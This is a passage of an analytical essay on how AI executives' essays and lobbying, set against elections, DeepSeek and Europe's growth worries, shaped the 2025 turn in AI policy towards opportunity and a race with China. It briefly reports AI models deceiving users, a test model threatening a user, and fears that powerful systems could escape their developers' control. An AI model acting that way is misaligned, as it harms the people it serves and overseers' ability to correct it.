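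Amodei had also changed the purpose of the lead since 2023. He had told the Senate that a slowdown might be necessary and that control of the supply chain would leave room for strict standards. In the entente, the coalition scales quickly and uses its lead to gain military superiority and perhaps a lasting advantage. He did not mention using any of the lead for safety. He may have thought this was obvious, since he had begun by assuming that everything goes right, but a reader who turned straight to the section on peace would find a plan for a race with no provision for slowing down.

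In a footnote, Amodei credited the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, and said that the paper laid out roughly the same plan. The United States had also been restricting chip exports to China since 2022, two years before the essay. At least some of the essay's ideas about competition with China therefore came from policy circles, as the reflection hypothesis would predict.

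### The case for chip controls

Amodei returned to chips on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Shares in Nvidia, the American chipmaker, fell by about 17 per cent. Brookings, an American think tank, argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), also published on 29 January, that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with fewer chips.

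Amodei replied to this kind of argument with a calculation about DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold each year. The American models being compared with V3 were roughly a year old, so an equally good model should have cost a quarter as much to train. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models by about a factor of two in training cost, which lowered its expected cost to one-eighth of theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3. By this reckoning, DeepSeek's cost reduction matched the trend or was slightly smaller than the trend predicted. He considered it significant only because a Chinese company was the first to achieve it.

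Amodei thought export controls would matter more for the next step, building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He expected companies to do this in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would take millions of advanced chips, while DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips more easily than a hundred billion. If China obtained millions of chips, it could match the United States in AI and perhaps overtake it in military power. If it did not, America and its allies would be the only ones with such systems, at least for a time, and might make their lead permanent. He therefore called well-enforced controls the most important factor in determining which of these outcomes would occur.

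Amodei and Brookings disagreed about the effects of scarcity. Amodei denied that it had driven DeepSeek's innovations, since the company was not much shorter of resources than American developers. He also expected everyone to copy the efficient methods and spend the savings on larger models, so the side with more chips would still win. His argument is persuasive if scale continues to decide who wins, but Brookings has the better argument if clever methods can replace scale.

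### Objections to the race

The entente's sharpest critic, the physicist Max Tegmark, shared many of Amodei's fears. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. He noticed the idea gaining support among national security officials, technologists and people who work on AI safety, and said some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He judged the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

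Amodei's own testimony is a strong argument for that verdict. In 2023 he told senators that AI systems were difficult to control even for developers who put safety first. If that is still true of the coalition's most powerful systems, building them quickly makes them more dangerous to the coalition itself, which could lose control of them even if it wins the race. An openly declared aim of military superiority would also give China a reason to hurry.

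Other critics doubted that the coalition would deserve its power. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, returned to the entente in its review of Amodei's January 2026 essay. The reviewer called his view of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected to developing so much power for the American military under Trump. Amodei had already conceded part of this, writing that the plan would need extraordinarily wise decisions about when to use the carrot and when to use the stick. But he offered no way to ensure that governments would make them.

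In an interview for *ChinaTalk* published on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Jordan Schneider raised a related difficulty, asking Amodei whether export controls are compatible with the belief that AI will help humanity as a whole. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote the week before, writing that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance and that "everyone should be able to benefit from AI". This is hard to reconcile with the entente, which makes the benefits conditional on supporting the coalition. The strongest argument he could make in reply is that a conditional offer is still better than war or a world run by autocrats with the best AI. Refusing to race does not stop others from racing, and the critics need to explain what China would do if America held back.

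Readers may also suspect Amodei of self-interest, because controls on chips for Chinese companies help Anthropic, and arguing for them requires no sacrifice from it. His argument may still be sincere. He wrote that the controls were not a way to "duck the competition" and that American companies still had to build better models.

### A missed opportunity in Paris

Anthropic thanked the French government for its efforts but called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It said the summit had neglected three issues, which it wanted at the top of the next summit's agenda. The first was the need for democracies to lead in AI and to govern the supply of chips. The second was security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic cited its own research showing that models can deceive their users if developers do not train them very carefully.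 The third was disruption to work, which could be the largest change to the labour market in history.

It also argued that voluntary promises were not enough. More than sixteen developers had committed to safety plans before the summit, and Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and help outside evaluators measure the dangers. This was clearly different from Vance's message. But Vance had promised the same audience that America would keep its lead, so the American government already agreed with the first item on the list and could ignore the rest.

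Amodei opposed the Trump administration's allies more directly in the *New York Times* on 5 June 2025. He argued against a provision in the president's policy bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened a user, and compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials. He understood the motives for the moratorium but called it "far too blunt an instrument" (The Verge Today, *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*). He thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off", a remark Fortune (2025) repeated.

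Amodei wanted a national standard instead of the moratorium, one that would require developers to disclose how they test their models. This would have written into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing voluntarily. Readers of Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) objected that large companies like regulation because it keeps out competitors. The objection has some force, though a disclosure rule is a lighter burden for a newcomer than a licence. Amodei was asking for more regulation a month after Altman had told senators that requiring government approval of new models would be disastrous.

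### Smaller requests, the same warnings

Amodei asked for less in 2025 than he had in 2023. In his Senate testimony, he wanted models to be required to pass safety tests before release. In the Paris statement and the June article, he and Anthropic wanted companies to be open about their tests and plans. Under such a rule, a developer could release a model that had failed its tests, as long as it disclosed the failure.

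His own timetable makes the change harder to explain. He had told senators that AI might make large-scale biological attacks much easier in two to three years, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026, and he reduced his request just as that period arrived. In a later essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had chosen transparency in 2025 because it would produce evidence about the risks, which legislators could use to write precise laws. By the time he wrote this, he was asking for binding rules again.

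That is more of an explanation than Altman has given for dropping licences. It is also consistent with Amodei's 2023 statement that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Politics probably mattered too. Congress was considering whether to let states regulate AI at all, so a federal law requiring testing had little chance of passing, and a transparency rule may have been the most he could hope for. He was asking for less regulation than in 2023, but he did not tell people to worry less about AI.

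Amodei continued to present caution as part of Anthropic's identity. In a later talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, he cited the company's scaling policy and its decision to hold back the first Claude model for about six months. He said the delay had probably carried real commercial costs. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a close and often critical reading of Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Zvi found the essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before.

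### What readers could leave out

Even if Amodei's texts are consistent, readers have responded to them selectively. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, a review for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, called the 2024 essay "a breath of fresh air". Coverage of the DeepSeek essay was also selective. NBC DFW led with Amodei's remark that he did not see DeepSeek's own people as adversaries. 404 Media concentrated on the choice he posed between a world with one AI power and a world with two, and its sceptical reporter reluctantly chose "the US AI dystopia".

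Amodei has complained about the opposite distortion. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he denied having been too negative and said that his essays give equal room to risks and benefits, while clips on social media make him sound gloomy. His texts are balanced when taken together, but few ministers will have read both *Machines of Loving Grace*, where hope outweighs risk by more than five to one, and his Senate testimony, where the proportions are nearly reversed.

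A government that wanted to talk about growth or rivalry in early 2025 could easily borrow the essay's cures for cancer or its contest with autocracies without changing any policy. Repeating the essay's condition that everything goes right would have committed that government to act on what could go wrong. Amodei didn't explain in the essay what this would involve, but he had in his testimony the year before.

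## Looking for the essays in policy: borrowed wording, citations and direct advocacy

To find out whether any government borrowed from the essays in this selective way, a researcher has to look for uptake, meaning documented cases of policymakers using the essays' wording or ideas.

### How to trace a phrase

The search starts with wording distinctive to one essay, such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace* or "a few thousand days" from *The Intelligence Age*. The researcher looks for the earliest use of the phrase, in case the essayist had borrowed it too, and then searches later speeches and plans. If the phrase turns up, the researcher then checks whether the speaker had read the essay. A citation would settle that, and a speechwriter's notes might too.

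Most apparent matches fail. For example, the French foreign ministry's page on the Paris summit, France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025), first appeared on 22 January 2025. On it, the ministry describes "unprecedented opportunities that could revolutionize key sectors, including health, education and labour". Altman had written about medicine, tutors and jobs four months earlier, so the ministry could have taken the list from him. (It revised the page in 2026, so even the date of the wording is slightly uncertain.)

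But the list is older than Altman's essay. Leach (2026) reports in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that AI would "revolutionize" sectors such as healthcare and education. Dally's wording is closer to the ministry's than Altman's is, but this is poor evidence that French diplomats copied Nvidia, because people who praise AI tend to mention hospitals and schools. The word "opportunity" is even weaker evidence of borrowing, since governments used it in the first lines of the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

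Even when two statements have similar wording, it can be unclear whether one came from the other. Pichai said in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. A month later Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Axios that maybe the biggest risk was "actually missing out on the opportunity", a remark quoted in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Lehane may have picked up the line from Pichai, but it was also an obvious thing for an AI company to tell a government.

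### The speeches in Paris

The summit's most obvious borrowed phrase was Emmanuel Macron's "Plug, baby, plug," which he used to advertise France's nuclear electricity to companies that wanted to build data centres. Axios recognised it as a twist on Donald Trump's "Drill, baby, drill." The phrase is rare and its source is well known, so the borrowing can be traced, but to Trump rather than to an essay.

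Macron also told reporters that "we should not be afraid of innovation", though in the same remarks he called it dangerous to have no rules at all. Two days before the summit, Altman had written in *Le Monde* that "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop". OpenUK (2025) printed Macron's remark on innovation alongside Altman's, and the two sound similar. But the French commission had already made the case for innovation in March 2024.

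JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a line Fox News quoted in a report on Altman's praise for the speech. Opponents of regulation could have said this about many industries, so the wording doesn't link the speech specifically to the essays. Altman's praise shows that he and Vance agreed on something by then, but not that Vance had borrowed anything from him.

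None of the best-known lines from Macron's and Vance's speeches contains a distinctive phrase from the essays. This is mild evidence against borrowing, because reporters like to quote striking phrases. Confirming that no phrases were borrowed would require searching the full text of all the speeches, including those of Ursula von der Leyen and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister.

The British *AI Opportunities Action Plan* had its title before the essays appeared, and its recommendations on data centres and public data are too common to trace to any one author. A convincing match would have to be narrower, such as one of Altman's or Amodei's forecasts.

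### A forecast that reached Brussels

Von der Leyen did repeat such a forecast three months after the Paris summit. At a conference on the EU budget in May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he called powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) repeated this forecast alongside Altman's statement in *Three Observations* that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Von der Leyen or her staff could therefore have seen both claims without reading either essay.

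The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for its evidence. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission also named Yoshua Bengio and cited its own staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature.

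This is the best-documented case of a senior politician using the company leaders' claims, because her own institution confirmed the connection. However, press accounts of the reply name people but not which of their texts the Commission used. The officials may also have looked for sources only after receiving the request. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that at least one link in their reply came from ChatGPT.

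If von der Leyen did take the forecast from Amodei, she used his timetable but left out the benefits he promised. He had also given similar dates in warnings, including Anthropic's statement after the Paris summit, and Bengio is better known for his fears about AI than for his hopes. Expecting human-level reasoning in 2026 could therefore be as alarming as it is encouraging. The Commission later softened the claim. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, but meant only that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested.

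Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the problem goes beyond one speech. They quote the Commission's prediction, in its April 2025 AI Continent plan, that the next frontier models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also note that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, endorsed Huang while claiming that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. Shrishak works for the group that made the documents request, so he is a party to the dispute, but the quotations support the main point that European officials were repeating the industry's forecasts. Because Huang sells chips and does not run an AI developer, his prominence suggests that officials were listening to the industry in general.

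### What Altman asked Europe for

Company leaders can also influence policy by asking for something directly, as Altman did in *Le Monde* on 8 February 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*, he placed AI at the centre of an "existential challenge" for the EU's future, praised French investment in research and urged the EU to create better conditions for AI. In 2023 he had used "existential" for the danger that AI posed to humanity, but in *Le Monde* the danger was that Europe might have too little AI.

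Like *Three Observations*, the article came too late to influence the EU's endorsement of the summit statement. Altman had also been pressuring European regulators for years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report that he said OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. He said this in May 2023, the same month he told US senators to consider licences. If Altman helped change European minds about regulation, he began more than a year before his first abundance essay.

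OpenAI also approached policymakers in person. On 7 February 2025 it announced that it was bringing its "AI Economics" events to Paris, where officials would discuss how AI could drive growth (OpenAI, 2025). Its executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders cared more about getting huge data centres built in their countries than about safety. That account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in making its products sound sought after. If it is accurate, the leaders already wanted what OpenAI was offering, which fits the reflection hypothesis better than the driver hypothesis.

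James Manyika of Google, who had signed the extinction statement, welcomed the summit's new focus on opportunity. He told reporters that earlier conversations had concentrated too much on risks, according to VOV World.

### A shared language in the Senate

Leach's study suggests that governments and companies were both familiar with the idea of AI as a race before 2025, so their shared use of it that year may not mean that one had recently learned it from the other. She examined the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, coded statements of one to six lines, and grouped the statements into themes.

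Leach found that industry witnesses and senators both believed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing the nation's values and interests against foreign rivals. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism". At the first hearing, in May 2023, Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. Dally later told the senators to be careful to preserve the American lead, and Rijul Gupta, who ran the AI company Deep Media, warned them against copying Chinese regulation.

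The competition frame was therefore established in the Senate 21 months before Vance spoke in Paris and 16 months before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. Abiri finds it in policy discussions worldwide from 2022. By 2025, people were using it to argue for different policies. In 2023 Altman called for both American leadership and licences in the same testimony. Abiri describes how politicians and companies came to argue that a country had to give up safety rules to win the race. Senator Ted Cruz put it more bluntly in March 2025, as Transformer reported: "If there are going to be killer robots, I'd rather they be American robots."

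The senators also talked about opportunity in 2023, sometimes with more confidence than the company leaders. Altman told them in May that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, in July, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach found that senators often dropped such doubts. Their enthusiasm predates the essays, and Altman's testimony is a more likely source.

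Leach thinks industry representatives supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but her examples don't establish that order. Coons raised the Chinese threat at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Cory Booker also said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. Dally used the same image two hearings later. If either man borrowed it, the executive did, but more probably both were using a cliché.

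Leach presents representative passages and does not count how often each idea appeared. Her numbers are also inconsistent, because she reports 21 witnesses but elsewhere says that ten of sixteen participants came from industry. The study is good evidence that companies and senators used the same language in 2023, but weak evidence about who got it from whom.

### What the companies asked Washington for

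In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a forthcoming AI Action Plan. The companies named the essays in their replies. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) suggested thinking of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and referred officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*. On its website, OpenAI (2025) introduced its proposals with Altman's claim that the world was about to enter the Intelligence Age.

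The companies had therefore brought the essays' distinctive wording to the White House themselves, which doesn't show that officials adopted it. Anthropic also made Amodei's "as early as 2026" firmer. In a summary of its submission, it cited his essay for the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

OpenAI also borrowed wording from the government, opening its submission with a sentence from Trump's executive order of 23 January about sustaining America's "global dominance" (OpenAI, 2025). An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon defended the document by saying that the company was writing for its audience and had to work out what the White House would be "receptive to". This is some of the clearest evidence for the reflection hypothesis, although it concerns a lobbying document rather than one of Altman's essays.

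Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared the submissions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies disagreed about chip exports, and Anthropic wanted more government oversight than the other two. The export rule in the table, drawn up by President Biden's administration, sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
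|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government able to test any powerful model, with compulsory tests if there is evidence of critical security risks | Voluntary tests, perhaps at a redesigned AI Safety Institute | Voluntary evaluations led by the Department of Commerce |
| Regulation | Stronger security standards at AI laboratories | Protection from liability and from state laws in return for cooperation | National rules in place of state laws, no "overbroad" disclosure |
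| Chip exports | Stricter controls, covering more chips | Keep the three tiers but put more countries in the top one | Rule may burden American cloud companies too heavily |

Anthropic also asked for enough new infrastructure to supply AI with 50 gigawatts of power, about 4 per cent of American grid capacity. OpenAI wanted the law to let developers train models on copyrighted material, and presented this as a matter of national security. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". OpenAI's request to override state laws was potentially the most far-reaching, because more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

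### What the final plan contained

The White House published its AI plan in July 2025. Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission. It praised the emphasis on infrastructure, federal use of AI, safety testing and security, but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI had also asked for infrastructure and more use of AI in government, according to the headings listed by The American Bazaar.

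The matches on infrastructure and federal use are poor evidence of influence. Trump had launched the Stargate data-centre project with Altman in January, before the consultation began, so the government already agreed with the request. Many others also responded to the consultation, and Just Security lists business groups, universities, think tanks and civil liberties organisations among them. With so many different proposals, some were bound to match the plan.

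A better test would be a request that the government had reason to refuse. Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, yet five months later the administration proposed stronger safety testing. All three companies had asked for some form of government testing, but they were not alone in this either. According to TechTarget, one think tank had urged the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a new focus. If the companies changed anything in the plan, it may well have been the testing proposals. That would be a concession to safety concerns, the opposite of what the abundance essays supposedly achieved.

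The request to override state laws is a weaker test because many Republicans already supported it. OpenAI and Google both asked for relief from state laws in March 2025, and in May the House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The companies may have encouraged the ban's supporters. Amodei opposed it, and it did not become law, as Abiri notes.

One passage of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) resembles Altman's warning in *The Intelligence Age* that scarce computing power would leave AI mostly to the rich. It proposes a financial market for computing power, modelled on commodity markets, and wider access for researchers to private companies' computers and models. However, the proposal is based partly on an existing federal pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource. Leach recounts that in March 2020 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt,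 a former chief executive of Google, recommended public funding for AI research infrastructure. Wider access to computing was therefore on Washington's agenda more than four years before Altman's essay, and people from the technology industry had helped put it there.

Officials may still have copied from the companies without citing them. OpenAI's submission carried a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", so a missing citation would be weak evidence against copying. Drafts of the plan or officials' correspondence could show where a proposal came from.

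Direct advocacy is easier to trace in policy than the essays are. The companies' submissions contain dated, specific requests that can be compared with the government's decisions, although no match proves that a company changed the outcome. The clearest traces of the essays are in the press and in the companies' own documents. Von der Leyen's forecast is the closest example of a policymaker drawing on the essays, but she may have got it from an interview or a newspaper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the essays because lobbyists, unlike essayists, write for the record. Still, anyone who believes that company leaders moved governments towards opportunity has better reason to look at the leaders' public and private requests than at their blogs.

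## Other causes of the shift, and how to weigh them

Governments had five important reasons, independent of essays or lobbyists, to talk less about danger: the American election, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Europe's worries about its economy, the cost of building AI, and a reaction against the warnings of 2023. If one of these pressures also affected the company leaders before they wrote, it could be a cause of both the essays and the official speeches. The table shows when the main events happened relative to the publication of *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024.

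| Cause | Before the essay | After the essay |
|---|---|---|
| US election | Republican platform, July 2024 | Vote, 5 November 2024; Trump's orders, 20 and 23 January 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | Release, 20 January 2025 |
| Europe's growth agenda | Draghi report, 9 September 2024 | EU investment pledge and withdrawal of the AI liability directive, 11 February 2025 |
| Capital and power | White House meeting on data centres, 12 September 2024 | Stargate, 21 January 2025 |
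| Reaction against the warnings | Criticism from June 2023 | Veto of California's SB 1047, 29 September 2024 |

### The American election

In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement about "removing barriers to American leadership" in AI, telling officials to undo policies based on Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

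For Washington, the path from cause to effect is short and well documented. The Republicans made a promise, won the election and kept the promise, and Vance explained the new policy in Paris three weeks later. They made the promise two months before *The Intelligence Age* appeared, so they did not need Altman's essay to turn against Biden's safety policy.

The election explains less about the framing of AI as a competition with China, because both parties used it. In his farewell address of 15 January 2025, which Abiri cites, Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards but also insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China", and the Republican Ted Cruz said much the same. A Democratic president would probably have continued the rivalry with China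 while keeping more of the safety policy.

Altman's and Amodei's essays cannot simply reflect Trump's victory, because both came out before the election, when the polls were close. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* six weeks before the vote, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* less than four weeks before it. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund only later. Both men could have been hedging, since an essay about prosperity offends neither party, but a hedge would have suited them whoever won.

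### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, said the model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. R1 gave Sacks a new argument for the decision but cannot have caused it, because the Republicans had announced it six months earlier.

The model could still have changed the speeches in Paris three weeks later. Rob Reich, a political scientist interviewed by Stanford HAI, named three causes of the summit's turn to opportunity. The first two were France's ambitions for its own industry and a movement for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek came last, "like a flash flood", and drew more attention to the contest between countries. This order fits the dates, because the French had chosen their agenda long before R1 appeared. Reich also thought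 DeepSeek's success undermined a popular argument against safety rules, that people who asked for caution were just protecting the established companies. That was harder to claim if a newcomer could reach the frontier cheaply.

R1 may have surprised people more than it should have. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts the talk of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, but adds that later analysis found the model's performance roughly predictable from existing trends. Several analysts concluded that the United States should restrict China's access to chips, and did not think it needed to speed up its own development. Sacks used R1 to argue for deregulation, so the lessons people drew from it depended a good deal on the policy they already favoured.

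R1 also cannot explain the essays of autumn 2024, which came before it, unless Altman and Amodei expected a Chinese breakthrough. Amodei did anticipate a contest with China in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Altman named no rival in *The Intelligence Age*. The clearest example of R1 affecting a leader's writing is Amodei's later essay on export controls.

### Europe's growth agenda

European leaders were worried about growth well before the essays. In September 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to study why the EU was falling behind economically. He published his report two weeks before *The Intelligence Age*. He called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year and blamed part of Europe's weakness in digital technology on heavy and overlapping rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

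The European Commission turned many of his recommendations into a programme in January 2025. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Macron announced €109 billion for France. The hosts were using these pledges to attract investors, which gave them a practical reason to sound optimistic.

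On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew the AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Because the Commission prepares such programmes over months, Draghi's criticism of overlapping rules is a more likely influence than a speech given that morning, though the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Vance.

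The 2024 essays have little to do with Europe's problems, so Draghi probably didn't prompt them. He may have influenced what Altman later told Europeans. Draghi used the phrase "existential challenge" in the foreword to his report five months before Altman used it in *Le Monde*, so any borrowing would have been Altman's. But politicians use the phrase often, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

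### Money and electricity

Global investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, according to Pérez-Urbina. Developers needed still more money for data centres, as well as land, permits and a lot of electricity, which they could not get without governments. Executives who wanted power stations approved had good reason to talk about growth, as did ministers who wanted data centres built in their own countries.

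The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed sharply about AI safety, but both wanted to build AI data centres. On 12 September 2024 Biden's officials met Altman, Amodei and other company heads at the White House to discuss power for them. *The Intelligence Age*, which warned about scarce computing power, appeared eleven days later. In January 2025 Biden signed an order opening federal land to data centres, and a week later Trump announced Stargate with Altman beside him.

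Unlike the election and R1, the need for capital and power was already affecting both governments and company leaders before the essays, so it could have made both groups more optimistic without either persuading the other.

However, the companies were also persuading governments of that need. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Stargate as a case of hype about AGI turning into industrial infrastructure, justified by the need to stay competitive. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that combining economic goals with national security wins American AI firms "patronage" from their own government and possibly from others. If that is right, the leaders did influence governments, but by asking them to support particular projects.

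The need for money doesn't determine what a chief executive writes, either. Anthropic also depended on outside investors, but Amodei kept warning about catastrophe. OpenAI was taking billions from Microsoft in early 2023, when Altman was writing about existential risk.

### The reaction against the warnings of 2023

The backlash against talk of extinction began within weeks of the extinction statement and came from both supporters and critics of AI. Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 to argue against regulation. In the same month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI, questioned whether the extinction warnings deserved serious attention. She distrusted people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. A *Nature* editorial that year also called for renewed attention to the harms AI was already causing.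 By September the Carnegie Endowment (2023) was cautioning that small improvements to current methods might never reproduce the full range of human intelligence.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call the complaint about neglected harms the Distraction Argument and break it into premises. The first is that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debate, and turns public discussion and legislation towards future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

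The paper found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed scientists at the same time. This is a common-cause argument like the one for capital and power. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, but its explanation is reasonable.

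Gebru wanted stricter rules for existing AI and Andreessen wanted fewer rules, but neither wanted governments to focus on extinction risk. Their combined pressure could explain why the Paris statement dropped catastrophic risk and instead covered jobs, the environment and market concentration. The election and R1 do not explain that change in topics.

The criticism could also have changed the leaders' writing. Amodei began *Machines of Loving Grace* by denying that he was a pessimist, perhaps because he was tired of the accusation. Pérez-Urbina goes further and argues that the prominence of safety talk in early 2023 provoked other members of the AI elite into minimising or dismissing concerns. His evidence is again the timing of a few texts, and most of his sample dates from after ChatGPT's launch.

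The fight over California's SB 1047 is harder to interpret. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI opposed it. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill six days after *The Intelligence Age* appeared.

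Newsom's stated reasons do not fit the opportunity frame well. He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He may have had other motives, including the state's interest in its AI companies. Investors used the competition frame in their campaign against the bill, before the essays appeared, but this doesn't show that the frame persuaded him.

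### Who built the race with China

The election, R1 and Stargate all mattered more because people believed that the United States and China were racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks this story came almost entirely from people connected with the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw on his work and agree that China does not yet seem determined to race.

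Some of his evidence concerns China itself. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), he and Kristy Loke reported that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of their influential advisers did not think it was imminent. The government wanted factories, shops and public services to adopt AI, partly to make the economy less dependent on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. They did see a race between American companies, which cited China when they lobbied against regulation.

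The rest of his evidence is about the Americans who promoted the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a paper he co-wrote, begins in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a "sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders warned of China's progress and called for much more military spending on AI.

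In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". In March 2025, OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer.

Transformer accepts that some people telling this story sincerely believe it. It also discloses that its main funder has supported two of the research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip policy, so its criticism also applies to its own backers.

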